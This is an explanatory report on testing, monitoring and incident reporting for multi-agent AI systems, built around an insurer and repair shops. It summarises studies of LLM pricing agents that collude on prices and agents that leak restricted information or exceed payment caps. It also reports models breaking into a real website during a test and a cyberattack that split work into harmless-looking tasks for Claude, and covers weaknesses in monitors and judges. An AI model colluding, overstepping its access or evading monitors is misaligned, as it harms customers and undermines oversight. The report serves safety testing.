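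Unclear testing arrangements can be dangerous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website during a test by an outside company, Irregular. The models had internet access by mistake, and the website had the same name as a fictional company in the simulation. A person familiar with these cases told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would work. An insurer and a repairer should agree in writing whether any part of their test can reach the internet, and check that their invented businesses do not share a name or web address with real ones.

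The number of tests is another obstacle. If ten insurers and 50 repairers tested every pairing, they would need 500 joint tests, and each new version of an insurer's agent would require 50 more. A marketplace could reduce this by keeping five reference agents that every member has to test against. A new version would then need only five tests, though the marketplace would have to change the reference agents from time to time so that firms did not design their agents around them.

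AI safety institutes from several countries carried out a joint exercise to test agents in 2025. Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those for cybersecurity. The institutes tested agents individually, so the exercise did not measure how agents affect one another. It is more useful as an example of how organisations can agree on common tasks and scoring.

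The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has a £50 million programme called Scaling Trust, which aims to let agents coordinate and negotiate securely on behalf of different people. ARIA's plans include an arena for testing these agents against adversaries. If ARIA opens the arena to businesses, an insurer and a repairer could test their agents together without building their own environment. They would need to add their own insurance claims, faults and pass marks, because an agent that withstands a general attack can still misunderstand who approved a payment.

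## How emergent behaviour is measured

A bad result in a system-level test does not prove that the agents' interaction caused it. The insurer's system might pay a claim wrongly because the intake and assessment agents misunderstood each other, or because the assessment agent would have misread that policy anyway. To find out which, a tester has to run the same agents on the same claims under different conditions.

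### Comparing agents alone and together

The tester first runs each agent alone and gives it correct input. Then the agents work together as they would in use. In two further conditions, the tester interferes with their communication. Suppose the intake agent attaches a free-text note to each claim form. The tester can cut this channel by deleting the notes, or shuffle it by giving each claim a note from a different claim. These results are invented:

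| Condition | Correct payments |
|---|---|
| Predicted from the agents alone | 95.5% |
| Together | 90% |
| Together, notes deleted | 95% |
| Together, notes shuffled | 94% |

Deleting the notes almost restores the predicted accuracy, so the notes cause most of the loss. Shuffled notes do little harm, so the extra text is not the main problem. The assessment agent makes errors when a note is about the claim it is assessing, perhaps because it treats the intake agent's guesses as facts.

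The interaction effect is the joint system's outcome minus the outcome predicted from the agents alone, so it depends on how the tester makes the prediction. Suppose that on 1,000 claims, the intake agent alone gets 20 wrong, the assessment agent 30 and the payment agent 10. If their errors are independent, the tester should expect 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 94.1%, of payments to be correct. If the intake and payment agents fail only on claims that the assessment agent also gets wrong, the figure is 97%. A tester who gave all three agents the same claims can count those on which at least one agent failed. If there are 45, the prediction is 95.5%. If the joint system gets 90% of payments correct, the interaction effect is then 90 − 95.5, or −5.5 percentage points.

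The choice of prediction method can reverse the conclusion. If the joint system paid 95% of claims correctly, a tester who assumed independent errors would conclude that interaction helped slightly, while one who assumed completely overlapping errors would conclude that it did harm. The tester should therefore report the prediction method and choose it before seeing the joint result.

### The collusion index for markets

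For prices, running an agent alone gives the wrong baseline. A seller without competitors should charge the monopoly price, so two agents that keep prices high together may behave just as each did alone. Economists instead calculate two benchmarks. The competitive profit is what firms earn at the Nash price, where no firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set every price. The collusion index places the observed profit between them:

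Collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 200 and the agents earn 170, the index is 70 ÷ 100, or 0.7.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but it could not send messages and was not given the demand formula. They ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Both prompts asked for high long-run profit without mentioning collusion, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit brought profits close to the monopoly level. The other prompt included the statement that a lower price usually sells more, and average profit under it still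 corresponds to an index of about 0.55.

Fish and colleagues also tested a possible cause. They rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the agent for its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by a similar amount. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

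The result has held up with newer models, though its size varies. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the more collusive prompt. The index was 0.43 based on average profit and 0.60 based on the median. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the prompts, though prices were lower. With the more collusive prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

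These experiments gave both sellers the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, and Lee ran every combination of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Average index | Average price |
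|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT agents usually charged so much that customers stopped buying. This lowered profits as competition would, so a tester who looked only at the index would probably conclude that these agents competed hardest. Four of the Gemini markets got stuck at a price of 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. A tester should therefore report prices alongside the index.

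Lee's mixed markets also show why the choice of prediction matters. Lee predicts each market's collusion index by averaging the indices of the corresponding single-model markets. For Claude and DeepSeek, this gives 0.52, so mixing them appears to reduce collusion by 0.19. If the tester instead expects the more competitive model to set the level, the prediction is 0.24 and mixing appears to increase collusion by 0.09. The market with Gemini and Claude is less ambiguous, because its index is higher than either model's index in a single-model market. But once Lee corrects for having tested seven mixtures, none of the mixing effects is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence that the models differ.

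The agent that raises the price may not be the one that profits, so an investigator who tries to identify that agent by its profit could easily pick the wrong one. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and tended to keep prices high, while DeepSeek priced slightly lower and earned more. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, the agent with the higher price also earned less.

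Researchers also disagree on how far extra sellers protect customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four Claude sellers averaged about 44% above that level. The choice of model may explain much of this difference, but the percentages are hard to compare between markets. A price 22% above the competitive level is about 72% of the way to the monopoly price in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used, but 41% in Lee's.

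Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, so stronger models may behave differently. All these markets are also much simpler than real ones. Researchers can calculate the benchmarks exactly because they wrote the formula for demand, but nobody has that formula for a real market such as car repairs. The index depends on the benchmarks, so if the competitive profit in the first example were 130 instead of 100, the index would fall from 0.7 to 0.57 without any change in the agents' behaviour.

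Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation of a market with invented customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The simulation is used to study how much economic welfare the market produces and how vulnerable it is to manipulation and bias. Welfare is the total benefit to both sides. For example, if a customer values a repair at £600 and the shop with the lowest costs can do it for £400, the most welfare possible is £200. If the customer's agent picks a shop with costs of £450, welfare is £150, or 75% of the maximum.

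Welfare would be the same whether the customer paid the cheapest shop £410 or £590, because the price only divides the gain between them. A test of repairers' agents therefore needs both welfare, to detect poor matches, and the collusion index, to detect high prices.

### Conventions and collective bias

Some group behaviour doesn't involve prices, such as agents adopting a shared convention. Suppose 20 agents handle claims in changing pairs, and the two agents in each pair have to choose the same label for a finished claim, either "settled" or "closed". The agents remember whether their recent choices matched. If nearly all of them eventually use one label, the group has converged on a convention. The tester can measure how often pairs match and how many rounds the group takes to converge.

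Agreement alone does not prove that the agents influenced each other. If each agent chooses "settled" 90% of the time when tested alone, two agents that have had no contact will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The tester should compare the group's agreement rate with the rate for such pairs.

Collective bias is a preference that appears in a group even though its members show none when tested alone. Suppose agents must agree on one of two labels, "settled" or "closed", and each agent alone picks them equally often. If the tester runs 100 separate groups, about half should agree on each label. If 80 agree on "settled", the groups are biased. One possible cause, which a test of the agents' first choices would miss, is that they give up "closed" after one failed match but keep "settled" until they have failed twice.

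Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied both effects in groups of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. A critique of their work, *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raises the concern that a model may have read about such experiments in its training data, so agents that seem to develop a convention may be reproducing it. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers accept that "more work is needed" but point to further results on how groups of models differ from single ones.

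The same problem could affect pricing experiments, since models may have been trained on economics papers and court cases about collusion. Fish and colleagues think this would make their results more worrying, because such documents keep accumulating. High prices cost the insurer the same wherever the agents learned to set them. The source matters more for predicting what agents will do, since behaviour copied from a famous experiment may disappear in a situation that looks different.

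### What information measures add

Sometimes neither agent's behaviour alone helps predict a failure, but the two together explain it completely. Suppose the intake agent records each amount with or without tax, the assessment agent reads it as with or without tax, and each chooses independently at random with equal probability. The payment is wrong whenever the two choices differ. An observer who knows both choices can always tell whether the payment is wrong, but one who knows only a single agent's choice can do no better than guess.

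Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Here neither agent alone provides any information about the error, but the two together provide one bit. Synergy is information available only from the parts together. Redundancy is information that several parts each provide, as when two agents make identical errors.

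Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used these ideas to test whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. One of the tests uses this score:

*S* = *I*(group now; group next) − the sum of *I*(agent now; group next) over all agents

*I* is the number of bits that the first item provides about the second. A positive score means the group's current state provides more information about its next state than the sum of what each agent provides separately. A negative score is harder to interpret, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent. If the group's state provides 0.6 bits and ten agents each provide the same 0.1 bits, the score is −0.4, even if the group contains some synergy.

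Riedl's main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so most targets require them to guess different numbers. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: a plain one, one that gave every agent a personality, and one that also told agents to consider what others might do.

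Riedl shuffled the records of the agents' guesses in two ways. One swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removed any stable roles. The other shifted guesses in time, so that each agent kept its own pattern but no longer lined up with the others. If the original records score higher than the shuffled ones, the score probably reflects coordination between the agents.

Riedl found strong statistical evidence of synergy across all the groups. But when groups were tested individually with this score, only about 3.5% were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. A different test, which looked at pairs of agents, identified 32% of groups. These measures are therefore much better for comparing hundreds of runs than for deciding whether one system has a problem.

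The prompts changed how the agents coordinated but did not significantly change how often they succeeded. Synergy alone did not predict success, but groups did better when they combined it with redundancy. Riedl interprets this combination as agents taking different roles while aiming at the same goal. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and used a stricter baseline, only groups with the third prompt still showed significant synergy in the pair test. The study covers one simple task, though Riedl found similar patterns with several other models.

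*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes synergy as a general criterion for emergence. Under this criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. This makes claims of emergence falsifiable, but the full calculation becomes impractical with six or more parts, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets.

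A safety tester also has to look for failures that involve no synergy. In the earlier example of a rush of storm claims, the assistants' behaviour would be highly redundant, but it could still overwhelm the insurer.

### Tracing a failure through the interaction graph

An interaction graph can help the insurer find which link to repair, which a score for the whole group does not show. Its points represent agents, tools and documents, and a line joins two points wherever one passed something to the other. The tester starts at the bad outcome and follows the lines back to the first step where something went wrong.

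Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, applied this method to a set of simulated office workflows. In one, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. A later summary leaves out that limitation, the customer database lists the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved. Each change is small, and someone who read only the email would not know which step to fix.

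Ma and colleagues count something as an interaction failure only if the records show where the agents interacted, how the interaction contributed to the failure, which organisational rule the system broke, and which steps prove it. They tested five workflows with ten models each, for a total of 1,158 runs. In one workflow, service agents could each compensate a customer up to a local limit, and together they exceeded the company's overall cap in 47 of 60 runs. In another, restricted information reached someone without permission to see it in 70 of 90 runs. A specialist agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. No model was the safest in all five workflows, so the insurer couldn't choose one from a single ranking.

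The graph also shows where a system stops its own errors. In the discount workflow, agents introduced false information at a handoff in 96 cases, and the system caught 60 of them before they reached the customer. In the permissions workflow, the agent that relayed answers to the requester passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

Repairing a link is another way to test whether it caused the failure. Ma and colleagues changed the permissions workflow so that the requester's access rights travelled with the request, and the leak did not recur in 20 new runs. Across all five repaired workflows, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 runs. These retests used only one set-up, and new audits found 30 other problems, so repairing a link does not make the whole system safe.

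### How testers grade the results

The most reliable grades come from records that need no interpretation. Ma and colleagues checked the compensation cap by adding up the payments in the ledger. The discount email was harder to grade because someone had to decide what its wording implied. For such questions, they used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge and required evidence they could check against the records.

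A language-model judge is fast and cheap, but it may share the agents' errors, since even different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose the insurer's agents pay 100 of 1,000 claims incorrectly because they misapply a policy exclusion. If a judge misses 10 of these errors, the measured error rate is 9%. A judge built on the same model as the agents might misapply the exclusion too, and miss 60. The measured error rate would then be 4%, and the system would pass a 5% limit despite a true error rate of 10%.

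If the second judge never rejected a correct payment, it would judge 940 of the 1,000 claims correctly, or 94%. A stricter judge that missed only 10 errors but rejected 60 correct payments would score 93%, despite catching more errors. The insurer should therefore test a judge on payments already known to be wrong and report how many it catches.

The choice of judge can greatly affect how many failures are found. Ma and colleagues gave several models the records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a planted failure. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged all 44, Kimi K2.6 flagged 41 and Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18. The instructions also affected how reliably the judge cited the records. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to cite specific steps in a fixed format, 80 of its 81 findings cited real steps. When it was simply asked for a written audit, only 42 of 87 did. A real step may still not support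 the conclusion, so Ma and colleagues checked that separately.

A judge from another company may help, though it can still share the agents' errors. It is safer to give the judge evidence that the agents did not have, such as the correct payment for each test claim. The insurer's staff should also grade a random sample of claims themselves, including claims that the judge passed, because they would miss the judge's own errors if they reviewed only the failures it reported.

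### Whether emergence is a real property

A sceptic could argue that behaviour only seems emergent when testers predict it poorly. The group's bias towards the label "settled" is hard to explain if a tester knows only each agent's first choice. A better test would show one agent a history of failed matches and record when it switches labels. The tester could then predict the group's bias without running the group. The compensation cap is even simpler to check, because adding up the agents' separate limits shows that together they might exceed it.

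Riedl and Rosas answer part of this well. In the tax example, no amount of data about the intake agent alone would help anyone predict a wrong payment. This follows from how the system works and doesn't depend on the tester's skill. But Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or over what period. If the tester treated the intake and assessment agents as a single part, the results would no longer show the synergy between them, though the insurer would still make the wrong payments.

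The evidence is compatible with emergence being a real property of a system divided into particular parts, even though an engineer who knows how those parts respond to each other may be able to predict it. Emergence does not require intention. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying that agents have human-like intent.

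In Lee's experiment, Gemini opened at 3.00 every time, so a single request was enough to predict its opening price. Its final price depended on the other sellers. Four Gemini agents averaged 2.29, while two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents averaged 1.82.

The insurer can find out which kind of behaviour it faces by trying to predict it. It could give its assessment agent hundreds of recorded messages from repairers' agents, including misleading ones, and use the replies to predict how new negotiations will end. Then it could run those negotiations with the real agents. If the predictions are accurate, testing with recorded messages may be enough for small changes to a prompt. If the predictions keep failing, the insurer needs to test the agents together each time.

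## Monitoring, retesting and incident reports after deployment

The insurer's approval covers only the exact models, prompts and tools that passed its tests, and some of these will soon change. A supplier may release a new model, an employee may reword a prompt after a complaint, or the bank may change how its payment service reports a refused payment. The insurer can delay some changes by fixing the model version and restricting who may edit prompts, but suppliers eventually retire old models. It can't restrict changes to the repairers' agents, which repairers can replace without telling anyone.

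### What should trigger a retest

IMDA warns that a small change to a complex system can have larger effects, and advises firms to decide in advance what triggers a review. The triggers it suggests include new models and tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new regulations. The depth of the review depends on the risk. A refined prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one.

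A light review of prompts could be a mistake when agents depend on each other. In the Tampere experiment, one ordinary sentence in the prompt affected whether agents rechecked their shared store. The insurer should therefore also consider which other agents use the output of the part that changed.

| Change | Example | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A supplier replaces the intake agent's model | The whole system, including injected faults |
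| Prompt | An employee rewords the assessment agent's instructions | That agent and every agent that uses its output |
| Tool | The bank reports refused payments differently | Every task that uses the payment service |
| Partner | A repairer's agent starts making counter-offers | The negotiation, jointly if the contract allows it |
| Business | The insurer introduces a new type of policy | Claims on the new policy and a sample of old ones |
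| Performance | Staff corrections double in a week | The corrected claims, then the agents involved |

IMDA's list does not include changes to a counterparty's agent. In federated governance, a contract can require repairers to announce new versions. In open governance, the insurer has to infer the change from the agent's behaviour. For example, it could record how quickly each outside agent replies and how much it usually asks for, and treat a sudden shift in both as a sign of a possible new version.

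### An upgrade that breaks a handoff

Suppose the insurer installs a better model in its intake agent. In the agent's own test, errors fall from 2% of claims to 1%. The old model wrote dates in the form "3 April 2026". The new one writes "03/04/2026", which is correct for a British customer. The assessment agent has not changed, but it reads such dates in the American order, as 4 March in this case. The intake agent's output still passes a conformance test, because the field contains a valid date.

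Swapping the day and month produces a different valid date on 132 days of the year (12 × 12 − 12), or about 36%. Other dates cause no trouble because they have only one valid reading, like "15/04/2026", or mean the same day in either order, like "04/04/2026". If most customers have held their policies for years, even a wrong date often makes no difference. Suppose one wrong date in ten falls outside the policy's term and the assessment agent refuses a valid claim. On 1,000 claims a day, the upgrade would prevent 10 errors at intake and cause about 36 wrongful refusals.

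A retest that checks only the final decisions on 20 old claims would miss these refusals almost half the time (0.964²⁰ ≈ 0.48). The insurer would need 82 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such refusal. Checking the handoffs takes far fewer claims here. If the tester compares the date the intake agent wrote with the date the assessment agent used, ten claims give a 99% chance of finding a mismatch.

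The insurer could also run the old and new versions side by side on live claims and let only the old one make payments. If nothing else differs, the versions would disagree on about 46 claims a day, few enough for staff to read. Staff would find that the upgrade helped on 10 of these claims and did harm on 36. Requiring every agent to write the month in words would fix the problem, and the insurer would then repeat the test.

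### What to record about a population of agents

The retests will miss some changes, so the insurer also has to monitor the agents in use. IMDA recommends logging each step and each interaction between agents, starting with high-risk actions such as payments, and making sure nobody can delete the records. One of its case studies describes Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent keeps a tamper-proof record of every step, including actions blocked by the controls, which show where the system nearly failed.

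Even with a log of each claim, a pattern across thousands of them can go unnoticed. The easiest pattern to measure is the flow of messages between agents. If the assessment agent normally sends 5% of claims back to intake and the share rises to 15% after an upgrade, the two agents have probably started misinterpreting each other's messages.

Operators can detect synchronised actions from their timing. Suppose customers' assistants file an average of ten claims a minute. If they act independently, the count per minute has a standard deviation of about three (√10), so 30 claims in one minute would almost never happen by chance. Such a surge suggests that the assistants are reacting to the same event, such as a storm warning, but it isn't evidence that any of them has made a mistake.

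Staff can measure how an error spreads by counting the copies of a false note. If each false note leads to an average of 1.5 new ones in the next round, a single note leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round. If restricting access to shared memory lowers the rate to 0.8, the error stops spreading after about five false notes in total, including the original (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)).

Under single governance, the insurer can collect all of this. In federated governance, each firm sees its own agents and the messages it exchanges. A marketplace operator may see the traffic between members but not how their agents reached a decision. In open governance, nobody sees the whole population of agents. For example, a payment company sees payments, and a model supplier sees requests to its own models.

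The break-in at Hugging Face shows the effect of this split. Hugging Face had records of the attack, but another company held the records that explained it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents ran on two of its models, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

Even complete access may not be enough. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' messages may drift until people can no longer understand them, and that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last.

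### Alerts, rate limits and halts

IMDA suggests matching the response to how serious the alert is. Staff can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, but a serious one may require pausing the agent until someone has looked at it. For a catastrophic malfunction, the firm may need to shut the agent down and use a fallback.

The insurer might queue claims when more than 25 arrive in a minute, and stop the payment agent as soon as it tries to pay a claim twice. Queuing is better than rejecting the extra claims, because many customers may really have storm damage. As with trading halts, stopping the agents helps only if people can take over the unfinished work.

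These rules work because a computer can count claims and payments. It is much harder to detect a silent failure, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished but reports no error and ends with a fluent reply. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested monitors on 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. A monitor that read the model's internal activity ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 79% of the time. Ranking the runs by transcript length did so 64% of the time. A language-model judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence scores were no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

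The agent failed about 90% of its tasks, so a larger share of a monitor's alerts would be false in a system that usually works. Suppose 1% of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims go wrong, and a monitor catches half of them but also flags 10% of the good ones. Staff would receive 104 alerts a day, and only five would be for claims that had gone wrong. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such monitors to choose which runs people review, not to replace the review. An insurer that rents its model usually can't read the model's internal activity anyway.

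### Tracing a failure to an agent or a link

In the date example, staff can trace a wrongly refused claim to the mismatch between intake and assessment, and then replay the claim. The refusal disappears if they restore the old intake model or tell the assessment agent to read the day first. Since either change works, the failure lies more in the link between the agents than in either agent.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could trace failures automatically. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive error", meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and the experts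 were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

The study's best results were 53.5% accuracy at naming the agent and 14.2% at naming the step, but no single method achieved both. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time. The 14.2% result is only slightly better than random guessing, which would find the right step about 12% of the time. Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

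The methods worked better across many failures than on a single one. In the logs from one hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. An insurer could use such a tool to choose which agent to improve first, even if the insurer couldn't trust the tool's explanation of any one claim.

Later results are better, but not good enough to replace human investigators. *DeFA* (2026) gave the Who&When logs to 2026 models one step at a time. The models named the agent at fault 41–47% of the time and the exact step 22–27% of the time, and came within three steps in about 60% of cases. The comparison with Zhang's figures is rough because Zhang and colleagues averaged two groups of systems that *DeFA* pools.

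More complete logs helped considerably. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures together with the prompts and messages that each agent had received. Their best method for reading these logs correctly identified the agent at fault 66% of the time and the step where the failure occurred 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs and no information about the system's set-up, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%. The judge knew the correct answer to each task in these tests, which an insurer investigating a live claim may not. Still, the insurer should log what each agent received as well as what it sent.

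Results on the newest benchmark, Who&When Pro, suggest that failures are easier to attribute in single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded these runs from its test on the benchmark because attribution on them was "nearly saturated". According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark contains 12,326 failures, each made by adding one error to a successful run. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but real failures may have more than one cause.

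### When no single step caused the harm

Researchers disagree on which mistake to blame for a failure. Suppose the intake agent records £400 as £4,000, and the assessment agent, whose job includes checking the invoice, approves it. Under Zhang's definition, the decisive error is the intake agent's, because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the assessment agent, because the system could still recover until the check failed.

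*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. The study's three experts disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. When the researchers sampled models several times, the answers matched the experts' range of views well. The researchers conclude that the low scores in earlier studies came from benchmarks that accept only one answer.

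That is probably part of the explanation. But In and colleagues gave their experts no guiding perspective, whereas Chen's annotators had a rule for assigning responsibility and agreed fairly well before any discussion. An insurer can therefore reduce the disagreement by deciding in advance what each agent has to check.

Other failures contain no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and confirmed in only 66 that a step had made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have finished. By convention, the label then goes to the step where the agent stopped, so a rule that always picks the last step was right 67–96% of the time, even though it ignores everything that happened in the run. A tracing tool should have to beat that rule before anyone trusts its score.

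Finding the cause of a failure can be even harder when several agents are involved. Suppose the intake agent copies the wrong amount and the assessment agent overlooks an exclusion. A replay that corrects only one mistake still ends in a wrong payment, so neither correction looks decisive. The tester would have to try corrections in pairs, and 20 suspicious steps make 190 pairs. In Ma and colleagues' compensation workflow, no agent needed correcting. The company needed a control on the total because permitted payments added up to more than the cap.

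### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The duty covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined.

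The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", in the words of Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
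| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider can submit an incomplete report by the deadline and complete it later, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to restore an old model should therefore save the failed configuration and its logs first.

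It is not entirely clear whether the duty already applies. Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it is in force. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, and if the delay includes them, Article 73 will have little to apply to until 2 December 2027. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement, supports the second reading because it gives the later dates for high-risk rules in general.

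The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early-warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. The consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, according to the law firm Jones Walker, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft guidelines for assuming that an incident is a single event caused by one system. Their examples include a cyberattack in which the attackers gave Claude the work as separate tasks that each looked harmless. They want the guidelines to recognise harm from interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over many events. They also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly.

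The Act's wording answers part of the criticism by covering incidents that a system caused "indirectly", so a provider can't escape the duty to report merely because another agent contributed. But the provider has to recognize the link between its system and the incident. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent and a job-matching firm's agent together exclude older applicants, though neither does so alone. Each provider has half the records and could honestly conclude that its own system was not a likely cause. Final guidelines could help by telling providers to ask the other provider for records before ruling out a link.

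Providers of the most capable models have a parallel duty under Article 55. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### What incident databases capture and miss

Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news stories and voluntary submissions. They are good at recording striking events with an identifiable victim, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Reports under Article 73 go to authorities, and the article does not require anyone to publish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

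A database built from news stories will omit most near misses, such as a duplicate payment that the bank rejected. It will also omit harm that nobody notices, such as slightly higher repair prices. It may record a failure between two firms' agents under the name of whichever firm the press wrote about.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of risk unless they are divided by the amount of use. If one system has 12 recorded incidents in two million claims and another has three in 100,000, the rates are 6 and 30 per million claims. The system with fewer incidents is five times as risky, assuming that both firms' failures are equally likely to become public.

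Reports from outsiders would fill some of these gaps, because a repairer may notice odd behaviour that is missing from the insurer's logs. An investigator can combine two firms' accounts of one failure only if the firms were already recording a shared message number, the time, and the version of each agent before it happened.

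## What the tests can and cannot establish

Even a careful test supports only a few kinds of conclusion, most of which hold only for conditions like those in the test. The insurer's agents could therefore fail after release even if it had tested them well.

### What a result can prove

Tests can most easily prove that a failure exists, because one run is enough. If the payment agent sends £9,000 on a forged approval, the insurer knows that its system can do this, unless something specific to the sandbox caused the payment.

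A test can also measure how well the system contains a known fault. Suppose the insurer fixes the weakness, injects 200 forged approvals, and sees the system block them all. The insurer can then be 95% confident that similar forgeries succeed at most 1.5% of the time. That may not be good enough, because at a 1.5% success rate, a fraudster who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

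Tests can also show that one design does better than another under the same conditions. In the invented fault-injection test, the system paid twice in 6 of 200 runs without an extra approval check and in 14 of 200 with it. If the two versions processed different claims, luck could explain the difference, because its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about eight percentage points. The insurer would learn more by giving both versions the same 200 claims. Suppose both versions pay twice on five claims, only the old version does so on one more, and only the new version does so on nine more. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time.

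### How much a clean record proves

The calculation for the hiring system, which needed 299 applicants, also works in reverse. After *n* independent runs without a failure, it gives a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

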